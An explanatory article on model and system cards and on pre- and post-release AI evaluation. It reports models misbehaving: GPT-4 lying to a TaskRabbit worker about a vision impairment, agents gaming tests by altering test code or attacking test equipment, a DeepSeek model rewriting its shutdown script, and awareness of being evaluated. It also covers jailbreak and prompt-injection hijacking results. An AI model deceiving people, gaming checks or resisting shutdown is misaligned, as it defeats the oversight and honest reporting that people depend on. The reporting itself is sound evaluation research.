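# Evaluation of AI models after release, and how model cards report outside findings

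## What model cards report and what is studied after release

A model card is a developer's description of an AI model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. At release, most leading AI companies now publish a longer kind, called a system card, which also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before release, often on an early version of the model. Post-deployment evaluation is any systematic study of a model's behaviour or effects after people have begun to use it. Cards consist mostly of pre-deployment evidence, although later studies tend to be more detailed. Developers began publishing cards voluntarily, and some laws now require parts of this reporting.

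### The proposal of 2019

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, criticized developers for releasing models with very little information about how well they worked and for whom. Systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected spoke up. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

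As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each released model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections: model details (who built it, when, and which version it is); intended use, including uses the developer advises against; factors (the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary); metrics; evaluation data; training data; quantitative analyses; ethical considerations; and caveats and recommendations. The central section was the quantitative analyses, where they wanted developers to break results down by group and condition, and by combinations such as age with sex, because an average can hide a failure that affects only a few people.

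Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed men's smiles more often than women's. They concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out cheerful snapshots, where finding a smile matters more than detecting the absence of one.

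"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also includes an example card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing the words "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. By version 5, its developers had made the results much more even. The paper concludes that developers should update the card with each new release of a model. This recommendation doesn't cover what a developer should do when somebody learns something new about a model that has not changed.

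Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. They doubted that standards would soon become strict enough to prevent misleading cards, so they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside them.

Many developers adopted model cards but filled them in unevenly. In 2024 Weixin Liang and co-authors examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sections on evaluation and limitations were among those completed least often, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay on AI documentation. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed to two successive cards from Meta. The LLaMA card listed each source of training data with its share, while the Llama 2 card mentioned only a "new mix of data from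 publicly available sources". NTIA complained that readers of such documents can hardly tell what a company does not know from what it prefers not to disclose.

### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes one model, but people use products that may contain several. Meta gave this as its reason for introducing system cards in February 2022. It said it might use similar image classifiers to flag harmful posts in one system and to recommend content in another, and a card for the classifier would not explain what either system does. OpenAI later told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

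OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The card describes GPT-4-early, a version with minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI was releasing. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, starting in August 2022. Among them was a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation group is now a separate organisation called METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help.

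ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. Evaluators call such a set of prompts, tools, memory and control code a harness. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In one test, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. ARC nonetheless found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

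OpenAI reported the limits of that result alongside it. ARC never had the final model, which could take in longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem. It also could not fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further for the task. Fine-tuning is one means of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's strongest performance. When elicitation is weak, a failed task may be poor evidence of what the model could do. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the deployed version and do its own fine-tuning. Readers therefore had no outside result on this question for the model they could use. On 17 March, ARC's evaluators published more information in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

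Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to *Overview*, a page of a wiki about it. Developers still use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card and issues a separate Frontier Safety Framework report, while Meta published a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its model Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* treats them all as comparable.

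Longer model cards still have the defects of the 2019 template. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations. They argue that the template suits general-purpose models poorly because it has no dedicated place for safety tests and does not require developers to link each score to the benchmark and prompts behind it. They want developers to name and link to every outside assessment and make sure it concerns the model version the card describes. In their sample cards for two open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the row for third-party assessments is empty.

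Developers also publish two kinds of document that supplement the card. One is the addendum, which updates an earlier card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) extended the Claude 4 card of May 2025 to cover Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic's policy required a full round of catastrophic-risk tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone them, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran a voluntary set of automated tests and abridged versions of several others.

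A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risks from its models as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, along with its security and safeguards. It gives an overall level for each of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models.

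### The order of events around a release

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed a sequence that is now common. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first used the model internally, starting with a period of restricted access. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried to hijack a pre-release version with instructions hidden in the material the model was working on. Gray Swan estimated from 1,810 selected attacks that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the card on 3 September. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users got it within days.

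OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the card. By 29 September it had six entries, none of which added a finding from outside the company. On 9 September OpenAI clarified what its alignment tests could and could not establish, and rewrote its section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The card had shown the wrong scores for 19 days. The other entries add newer models and a new product, or note that some tests have changed.

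What people learn after a model's release gets into its card only if the developer updates it, and developers mostly do so to correct their own mistakes or to cover something new they are releasing. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) documents GPT-5.2, a successor model, and the recent addenda in the company's index, *Deployment safety*, include one for GPT-6.1 Terra under Astra's card. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI announced experiments on workers' performance and surveys of users, but such a card can contain only the plans for these studies, and the results have to appear elsewhere.

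Results from studying a model after its release often appear in the next model's card. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by breaking into the test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The figure for Sol is in Astra's card, so somebody still using Sol would have to know to look there. OpenAI also cautions that scores published at launch are for the version it tested then, and that the comparison scores in a later card may come from a later version of the same model.

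Incidents can also change a company's assessment of models already in use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Model cards published that spring predate this change.

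### Who evaluates, and what they can see

An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer runs it and third-party if any other organisation does, whether or not the developer cooperates. Third-party evaluators differ widely in what they can examine.

The developer has more information about a model than anyone else. It has every version of the model, the records of its training and, within limits, what users type. OpenAI drew several of Astra's tests from real use, including ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. But the developer also chooses what to publish, and it knows less about how the model is used outside the company. Anthropic wrote that it knew less about precisely how other organisations used Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own use.

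Outside evaluators who work under contract or in cooperation with a developer get access that the public lacks, on terms the developer has agreed to. The terms may include a redaction right, which gives the developer contractual power to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

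Government institutes also test models before release, with particular attention to national security. The UK AI Security Institute has done so since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the United States has a counterpart, long known as CAISI. These institutes have more expertise and standing than private evaluators, but not always better access. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The British institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. ARC had been in much the same position with GPT-4 three years earlier.

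Outside researchers whom the developer has not invited to test a model have only public access to it, so they cannot check much of its model card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's internal harnesses, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. It added that such practices are common across the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some points. Uninvited researchers do, however, test the model that people actually use, and they can publish without anyone's permission.

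All evaluators have to consider evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic noticed an apparent slight increase in evaluation awareness from Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 and called this concerning because it might make the company's assessments less valid. Evaluation awareness is one reason to study ordinary use as well as tests.

### Ways of studying a released model

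Researchers have five main ways of doing so:

- They test the public version, through the company's product or programming interface or, where the developer has released the model's weights, on their own machines.
- They run trials in which some people work with the model and others without it, to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help.
- They analyse records of real conversations, which show what users ask for and how the model responds when nobody has set up a test.
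- They collect incident reports, as the OECD does in a public monitor whose entry on Astra, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records a danger from which no actual harm had yet followed.
- They search population statistics, such as employment figures, for effects too spread out to show up in any single conversation.

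## A survey of 186 release reports and 183 later sources

The first large comparison of what developers and outsiders publish about AI models appeared in November 2025. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the reports that accompanied 186 model releases, along with 183 sources that mostly came out later, on how much detail each gave about matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. They did the work within the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation. In 2026 Reuel and colleagues published a revised version with 248 later sources. Most averages moved only slightly, but the revision added tables that let readers check the main comparison.

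### How the survey chose its models and sources

Reuel and colleagues gathered candidate models from several public lists, including a popular leaderboard and a report on AI safety in China. They kept official releases and left out versions fine-tuned by others. The 186 releases came from 54 developers and dated from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with 17, followed by Google with 15.

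The survey counted everything a developer published at launch, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts, as one report. If the developer had since updated a document, the survey used the latest version, so a later addendum could raise a release report's score.

To find later sources, the researchers searched developers' websites, ran keyword searches for academic papers and looked for public leaderboards. They kept only peer-reviewed papers from the keyword searches, then added some that team members already knew. In the November version, 152 of the 183 sources came entirely from outsiders and 13 entirely from developers. In the other 18, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. The researchers counted the developer's results for its own model as first-party and the rest as third-party.

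The seven dimensions come from a 2023 taxonomy by Irene Solaiman, one of the survey's authors, and others. They are bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The taxonomy also has a second level, which covers effects on people and society such as inequality or loss of trust. Reuel and colleagues left that level out because those effects depend on how people deploy a model. The survey's later sources are therefore usually tests of the model itself and seldom studies of what happened to its users.

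### Scoring an invented sentence

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension. The invented sentences below show roughly what a report on bias would have to contain to earn each score.

| Score | What the report must contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only general remarks | "We care about fairness and build our models responsibly." |
| 1 | A vague mention of a check or a problem | "We tested the model for gender bias before release." |
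| 2 | A concrete result, with too little about the method | "The model gave stereotyped answers to 12% of the questions in a gender-bias benchmark." |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result in context | "We asked 2,000 questions about occupations, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model gave stereotyped answers to 12%. All the questions were in English, so the result may not hold in other languages." |

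The scoring rules for costs differed slightly. A developer could earn 1 for environmental costs by naming its chips and training time, since a reader might estimate the energy used from them. Giving a figure for energy or emissions earned 2, and also showing how the figure was derived earned 3. Prices charged to customers did not count as financial costs.

These scores measure how fully an evaluation was described, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3 if its designers documented it well. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the evaluations were sound, but their abstract calls third-party coverage "more rigorous", which the scores cannot establish.

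For the November version, individual researchers did the scoring, with spot checks, and did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. For the revision, two people independently scored 390 items. They agreed exactly on 85.4% of them and were within one point of each other on 96.2%.

### What the scores were

In the November version, first-party reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. The revised averages are 0.77 and 2.64.

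Developers also differ in country, type of organisation and openness, and reporting habits change over time. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an ordinal regression, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to estimate how much the odds of a higher score change when the developer is the one reporting. The estimate is a log-odds ratio, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. For bias it was -3.71, so a developer's odds of reaching any given score or better were about 1/41 of an outsider's (e^3.71 ≈ 41).

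Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If an outside study of bias had odds of 41 to 1 of scoring at least 2 (a probability of about 98%), a comparable developer report would have odds of 1 to 1 (50%). The developer report would be about half as likely to reach that score.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. For unequal performance, the November estimate of -5.56 meant odds about 260 times lower, but after the researchers added more sources, the revised estimate of -4.66 meant odds about 106 times lower. For bias, the factor fell from 41 to 38. Reuel and colleagues wrote that the gap persisted across all seven dimensions, but their table supports this for only six. The exception is moderation labour, where the estimate was close to zero, with an interval from about -3.1 to 2.5, because they had found no third-party evaluations to compare.

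The revised tables from Reuel and colleagues show where developers left gaps and where outsiders were active. One outside study can contribute many evaluations, because each model it tests counts separately.

| Dimension | Release reports scoring 0 | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
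| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Moderation labour had the least coverage. It appeared in about 12% of first-party reports according to the November version, and about 8% according to the revision.

Reporting on bias and environmental costs also declined. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for two releases after that, and 1 for Llama 4. Google scored 3 on environmental costs for its 2021 model GLaM but 0 for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5.

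The decline was uneven. Meta still scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, recovered to nearly 0.8 by the end of 2024, and then fell to about 0.2 in 2025. Bias reporting rose to 1.09 in the last quarter surveyed, but that quarter had only 11 releases. The quarterly averages also depend on which companies released something that quarter, so comparisons within one developer are better evidence of a decline.

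Some developers published missing information later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results a year and a half afterwards. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out about six to eighteen months late. In the revised data, these later reports tended to be more thorough than the ones at launch. Reuel and colleagues point out that many people may already have chosen a model by then.

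### What people told the interviewers

The scores cannot show why a report leaves something out, so the researchers interviewed ten people, who all remained anonymous. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two in academia and one at a civil society organisation.

Some described deliberate omissions. A company employee who works on model design said that bias was not a priority "given the current political climate" and that "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell a product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Another employee, who develops evaluations, called the environment a "touchy subject" and said that companies did not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

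Interviewees linked the better coverage of sensitive content to the same incentives. An academic who develops evaluations said companies see toxic output as a risk to their reputation, but bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them.

Others described practical obstacles. One company evaluator said that good tests for most of the dimensions did not exist and that designing them was "incredibly time consuming". A non-profit employee mentioned a lack of research staff. Emissions depend on where the data centres are, and some companies rent computing power from providers that will not disclose the locations.

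These interviews make deliberate omission plausible, but they do not show how common it is. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers were to show them graphs of the trends before asking for an explanation. The remark about the environment was also about companies in general, so it is not an admission about a particular report.

### How far the comparison holds

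The averages of 0.72 and 2.62 are not comparable because missing information was scored differently. Each release report received a score on all seven dimensions, so a developer that published nothing about privacy got a zero for privacy. Outsiders did not get a zero when nobody had done a study. For moderation labour, the revised data contain 186 first-party entries and no third-party entries. Of the 1,302 release-time scores, 873 are zeros.

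Leaving out those zeros cuts the gap between the first-party and third-party averages from about 1.9 points to about 0.9. The 1,302 scores average about 0.56, so the 429 scores above zero average about 1.7, compared with the third-party average of 2.64. The published first-party average of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 because it includes what developers reported later. Outsiders still describe their evaluations in more detail, but much of the published gap comes from developers reporting nothing.

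The zeros matter to readers of a model card, who want to know whether it covers a subject at all. An equivalent figure for outsiders would count how many of the 186 models they had tested on each dimension, which neither average shows. Outside coverage is uneven. The revised survey found no outside evaluations of bias or privacy for models from the non-profit Ai2, and none of environmental impact for Anthropic's. Outsiders concentrated on well-known American models, followed by Chinese ones.

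The search method also favoured outsiders. Peer reviewers normally expect authors to explain their methods, so a published paper is likely to score 2 or 3. The keyword search excluded quick tests that outsiders wrote up on personal blogs, which would probably score lower, but developers' blog posts and press releases counted. Including leaderboards reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. Well-documented studies of many models also carry extra weight. The revised data contain 2,719 third-party scores from 231 sources, or about 12 per source, and just over half concern sensitive content.

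The researchers also looked at reports of outside testing by METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the UK AI Security Institute, done in cooperation with developers. They excluded these reports from the numbers because most dealt with subjects such as biosecurity, for which other researchers have written a separate reporting standard. This was reasonable for a survey of social impacts, but it means the averages don't show who reports best on dangerous capabilities.

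*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a later conference paper from 2026, covers part of the same subject. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Reuel and colleagues disclosed that some of them had worked on models or evaluations scored in the survey. They applied the same procedure to every source.

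### What outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they cannot use this method to find out how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or what those people earned. This helps explain why there are no third-party evaluations of moderation labour. Reliable figures on the data, money and infrastructure that went into a model also have to come from the developer or someone with access to its records.

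Of the 132 third-party evaluations of environmental costs in the November data, 123 concerned open models, whose weights the developer has released, and 9 concerned closed ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model and measure the electricity it uses. With a closed model, outsiders see only the answers the company's servers return. Even for an open model, measuring the electricity it uses when run does not show how much energy the developer used to train it.

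Reuel and colleagues want policies that require developers to disclose such information. They also suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith, since fear of bad publicity or lawsuits discourages disclosure. One academic they interviewed said outside experts should help set the rules so that companies don't capture the process.

### Disclosure of use and impact

Developers also hold most of the information about who uses a model and for what. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has examined what they disclose about this since 2023. It scores companies on 100 transparency indicators, covering topics from training data to the effects of a released model, which it calls "downstream impact". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that every company in the first edition was opaque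 about downstream impact. In the 2024 edition it was the least transparent area, with an average score of 15%, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Its key findings include a fall in companies' scores. The index team had added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so part of any change from 2024 may come from the new criteria.

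Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports for scoring, while the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The index therefore depends partly on what companies chose to submit, and it measures disclosure rather than the effects themselves.

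The California report also suggests that sites that host models could publish how often people download or query them. This would help most with open models, whose developers may have little idea who is using them.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also followed 13 organisations and found uneven progress in publicly documenting the impacts of their models. It adds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information that developers share privately. As a result, regulators may learn more about a model's effects without the public learning more.

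### Evaluation Cards

Even where developers and outsiders have both published results, a reader has to find them in separate papers, cards and leaderboards, and then work out whether they can be compared. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition released a public website to help with this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe how it combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (It is a different project from Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards.)

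The site takes test results and their settings from a shared database called Every Eval Ever. It gets descriptions of benchmarks from a tool that uses a language model to extract them from papers and code. It then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that results for one model appear together.

It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, one of a family of benchmarks. A "MATH" score from another source might be based on different questions or a different scoring rule.

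For each result, the site indicates:

- whether the settings that someone would need to repeat the test are missing;
- how much of the expected documentation exists;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result;
- whether differences in set-up make a comparison with another result doubtful.

Each model's page has a section, "Who reports what", that separates first-party from third-party results. In one example in the EvalEval Coalition's guide, 31% of a leading model's results were first-party and 69% were third-party, and some categories had results from only one of the two. The coalition advises policymakers to look for corroboration where no independent evaluation exists. Its site has instructions for researchers to add their own results and report discrepancies.

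Reuel and colleagues used the collection to check how completely evaluations were reported. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%. This comparison avoids the main problem with the 2025 averages because it excludes cases where only one side had published anything. Outsiders also look much worse in it than in those averages, because they too omitted most of the settings.

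Results can seldom be compared so far, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A single published score is therefore weak evidence of what another evaluator would find, particularly if its settings are unknown.

A missing field does not prove that an evaluator skipped a step. Reuel and colleagues limited the cards to information likely to appear in published documents, so they left out details such as what evaluators committed to before a test, learned in pilot runs or changed halfway through. The researchers expect preregistration and similar records to cover these. They did not require every field to be filled in because they feared that a long compulsory form would go unused, as earlier ones had. The site displays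 automatically extracted benchmark descriptions unedited, so any mistakes in them appear on the cards.

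## Testing DeepSeek's models after release without the developer

The Chinese company DeepSeek releases the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training), mostly under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. Outside evaluators can therefore test the models without a contract with DeepSeek or its consent. METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both published such tests in 2025, and CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models.

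### METR's three reports

METR wanted to know whether DeepSeek's models could do dangerous work on their own, such as hacking, copying themselves to other machines or speeding up AI research. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (February 2025) covers 83 tasks in these areas and in general software engineering. METR had hired experts to attempt most of these tasks and timed those who succeeded. The tasks took people between 5 minutes and 8 hours.

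V3 worked inside a harness called Triframe. At each step the model wrote a plan, then proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It scored each command twice, from -2 to 2, and the harness ran the one with the highest average score. A run ended after 10 hours or 2 million tokens (pieces of words).

METR usually ran a model at least five times on each task. It then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed to complete the task. Many tasks were variants of one another, so METR gave each variant less weight. Together, 16 variants of one task counted four times as much as a single task.

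A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. DeepSeek-V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes at a 50% success rate, similar to that of the best American models six months earlier. METR found no strong evidence of a new level of dangerous ability.

METR also checked the high score DeepSeek had reported for V3 on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. If V3 had memorised the public questions, rewording them should have lowered its score. METR had another model paraphrase these questions and also obtained 18 that GPQA's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases and about 10% better on the unpublished questions, so memorisation was unlikely. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but METR was able to confirm DeepSeek's figure without its help.

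METR's March report, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), covers R1, which reasons at length before it answers. On a slightly smaller set of 76 tasks, R1's time horizon was just over 35 minutes, compared with just under 33 for V3. The small difference surprised METR because DeepSeek's paper on R1 had reported gains over V3 of 30 and 38 percentage points on two programming benchmarks. R1 sometimes invented the output of tools it had never called and recovered poorly from its own mistakes, faults that benchmarks requiring only a single good answer do not expose.

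In June 2025, METR published estimates of the time horizons of six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, for 1,048 runs per model, and also used a set of other tasks to estimate the horizons.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success, in minutes (interval) | Horizon at 80% success, in minutes | Cheating attempts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
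| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 | 15 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. The intervals roughly support this conclusion, but they are too wide to rank the four DeepSeek models with confidence. The estimates also depend on the tasks used. V3's estimate fell from about 30 minutes in February to 18 minutes in June, although the model had not changed, so models are best compared within a single report.

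The horizon is also much shorter when a user needs reliability. R1 had a 50% chance of completing a 27-minute task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about four minutes.

### CAISI's evaluation of autumn 2025

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

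The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. In results that CAISI published that December, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and V3.1 scored 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1's was 89.0%.

The differences in security were larger. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%.

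CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, so the actual rates could be, for example, 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%.

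### How to test a public model from outside

The two organisations follow much the same procedure.

1. Obtain the model. CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls. METR used outside hosting companies, and for V3 it did so partly to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data.
2. Fix the version. "R1" can mean the model of January 2025 or that of May. Numerical precision also matters. For the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a compressed version because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users.
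3. Choose a harness and settings. METR's usual harness brought out too little of V3's ability, and switching to Triframe improved its results a lot. METR tried out such changes on separate practice tasks, so as not to tune the harness to the test.
4. Reproduce a score the developer has published. If the scores match, poor results elsewhere are unlikely to come from a faulty installation.
5. Run comparison models on the same tasks. CAISI gives every model the same harness and token budget. METR instead used whichever harness worked best for each model, which is fairer to an unusual model but makes the comparison less controlled.
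6. Inspect the runs. In June 2025 METR had another model flag suspected cheating and set those scores to zero. The agents had mostly written in the expected answers or altered the test code.
7. Report the uncertainty, including any runs left out. METR dropped about 3% of R1's runs because the hosting service had timed out.

Anyone can repeat the first steps and some of the tests with open weights, but not all of the tests. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and CAISI keeps several benchmarks private, because a developer could train on published tasks and benchmarks.

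### Downloaded weights and hosted services

A downloaded model has only the safeguards its developer trained into the weights. A company that offers the same model through an app or programming interface can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI had run the DeepSeek models from local weights. CAISI explains the consequences of this approach in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the safeguard tests in that assessment, it used American models with the filters in their public versions and Chinese models without added filters. It warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

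This comparison suits a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It could overstate the danger for someone who uses a Chinese company's app. It could also understate what a determined attacker can do, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out of the model. CAISI tested only what people could achieve through prompts, and it calls its results a lower bound.

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a newer DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

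On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires a second approval before the company releases the weights of a model already approved for its hosted service. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

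### Newer models and their developers' claims

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a technical report that put it level with leading American models about two months old. CAISI tested it the same month and placed it about eight months behind, near GPT-5. To combine benchmarks, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

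1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

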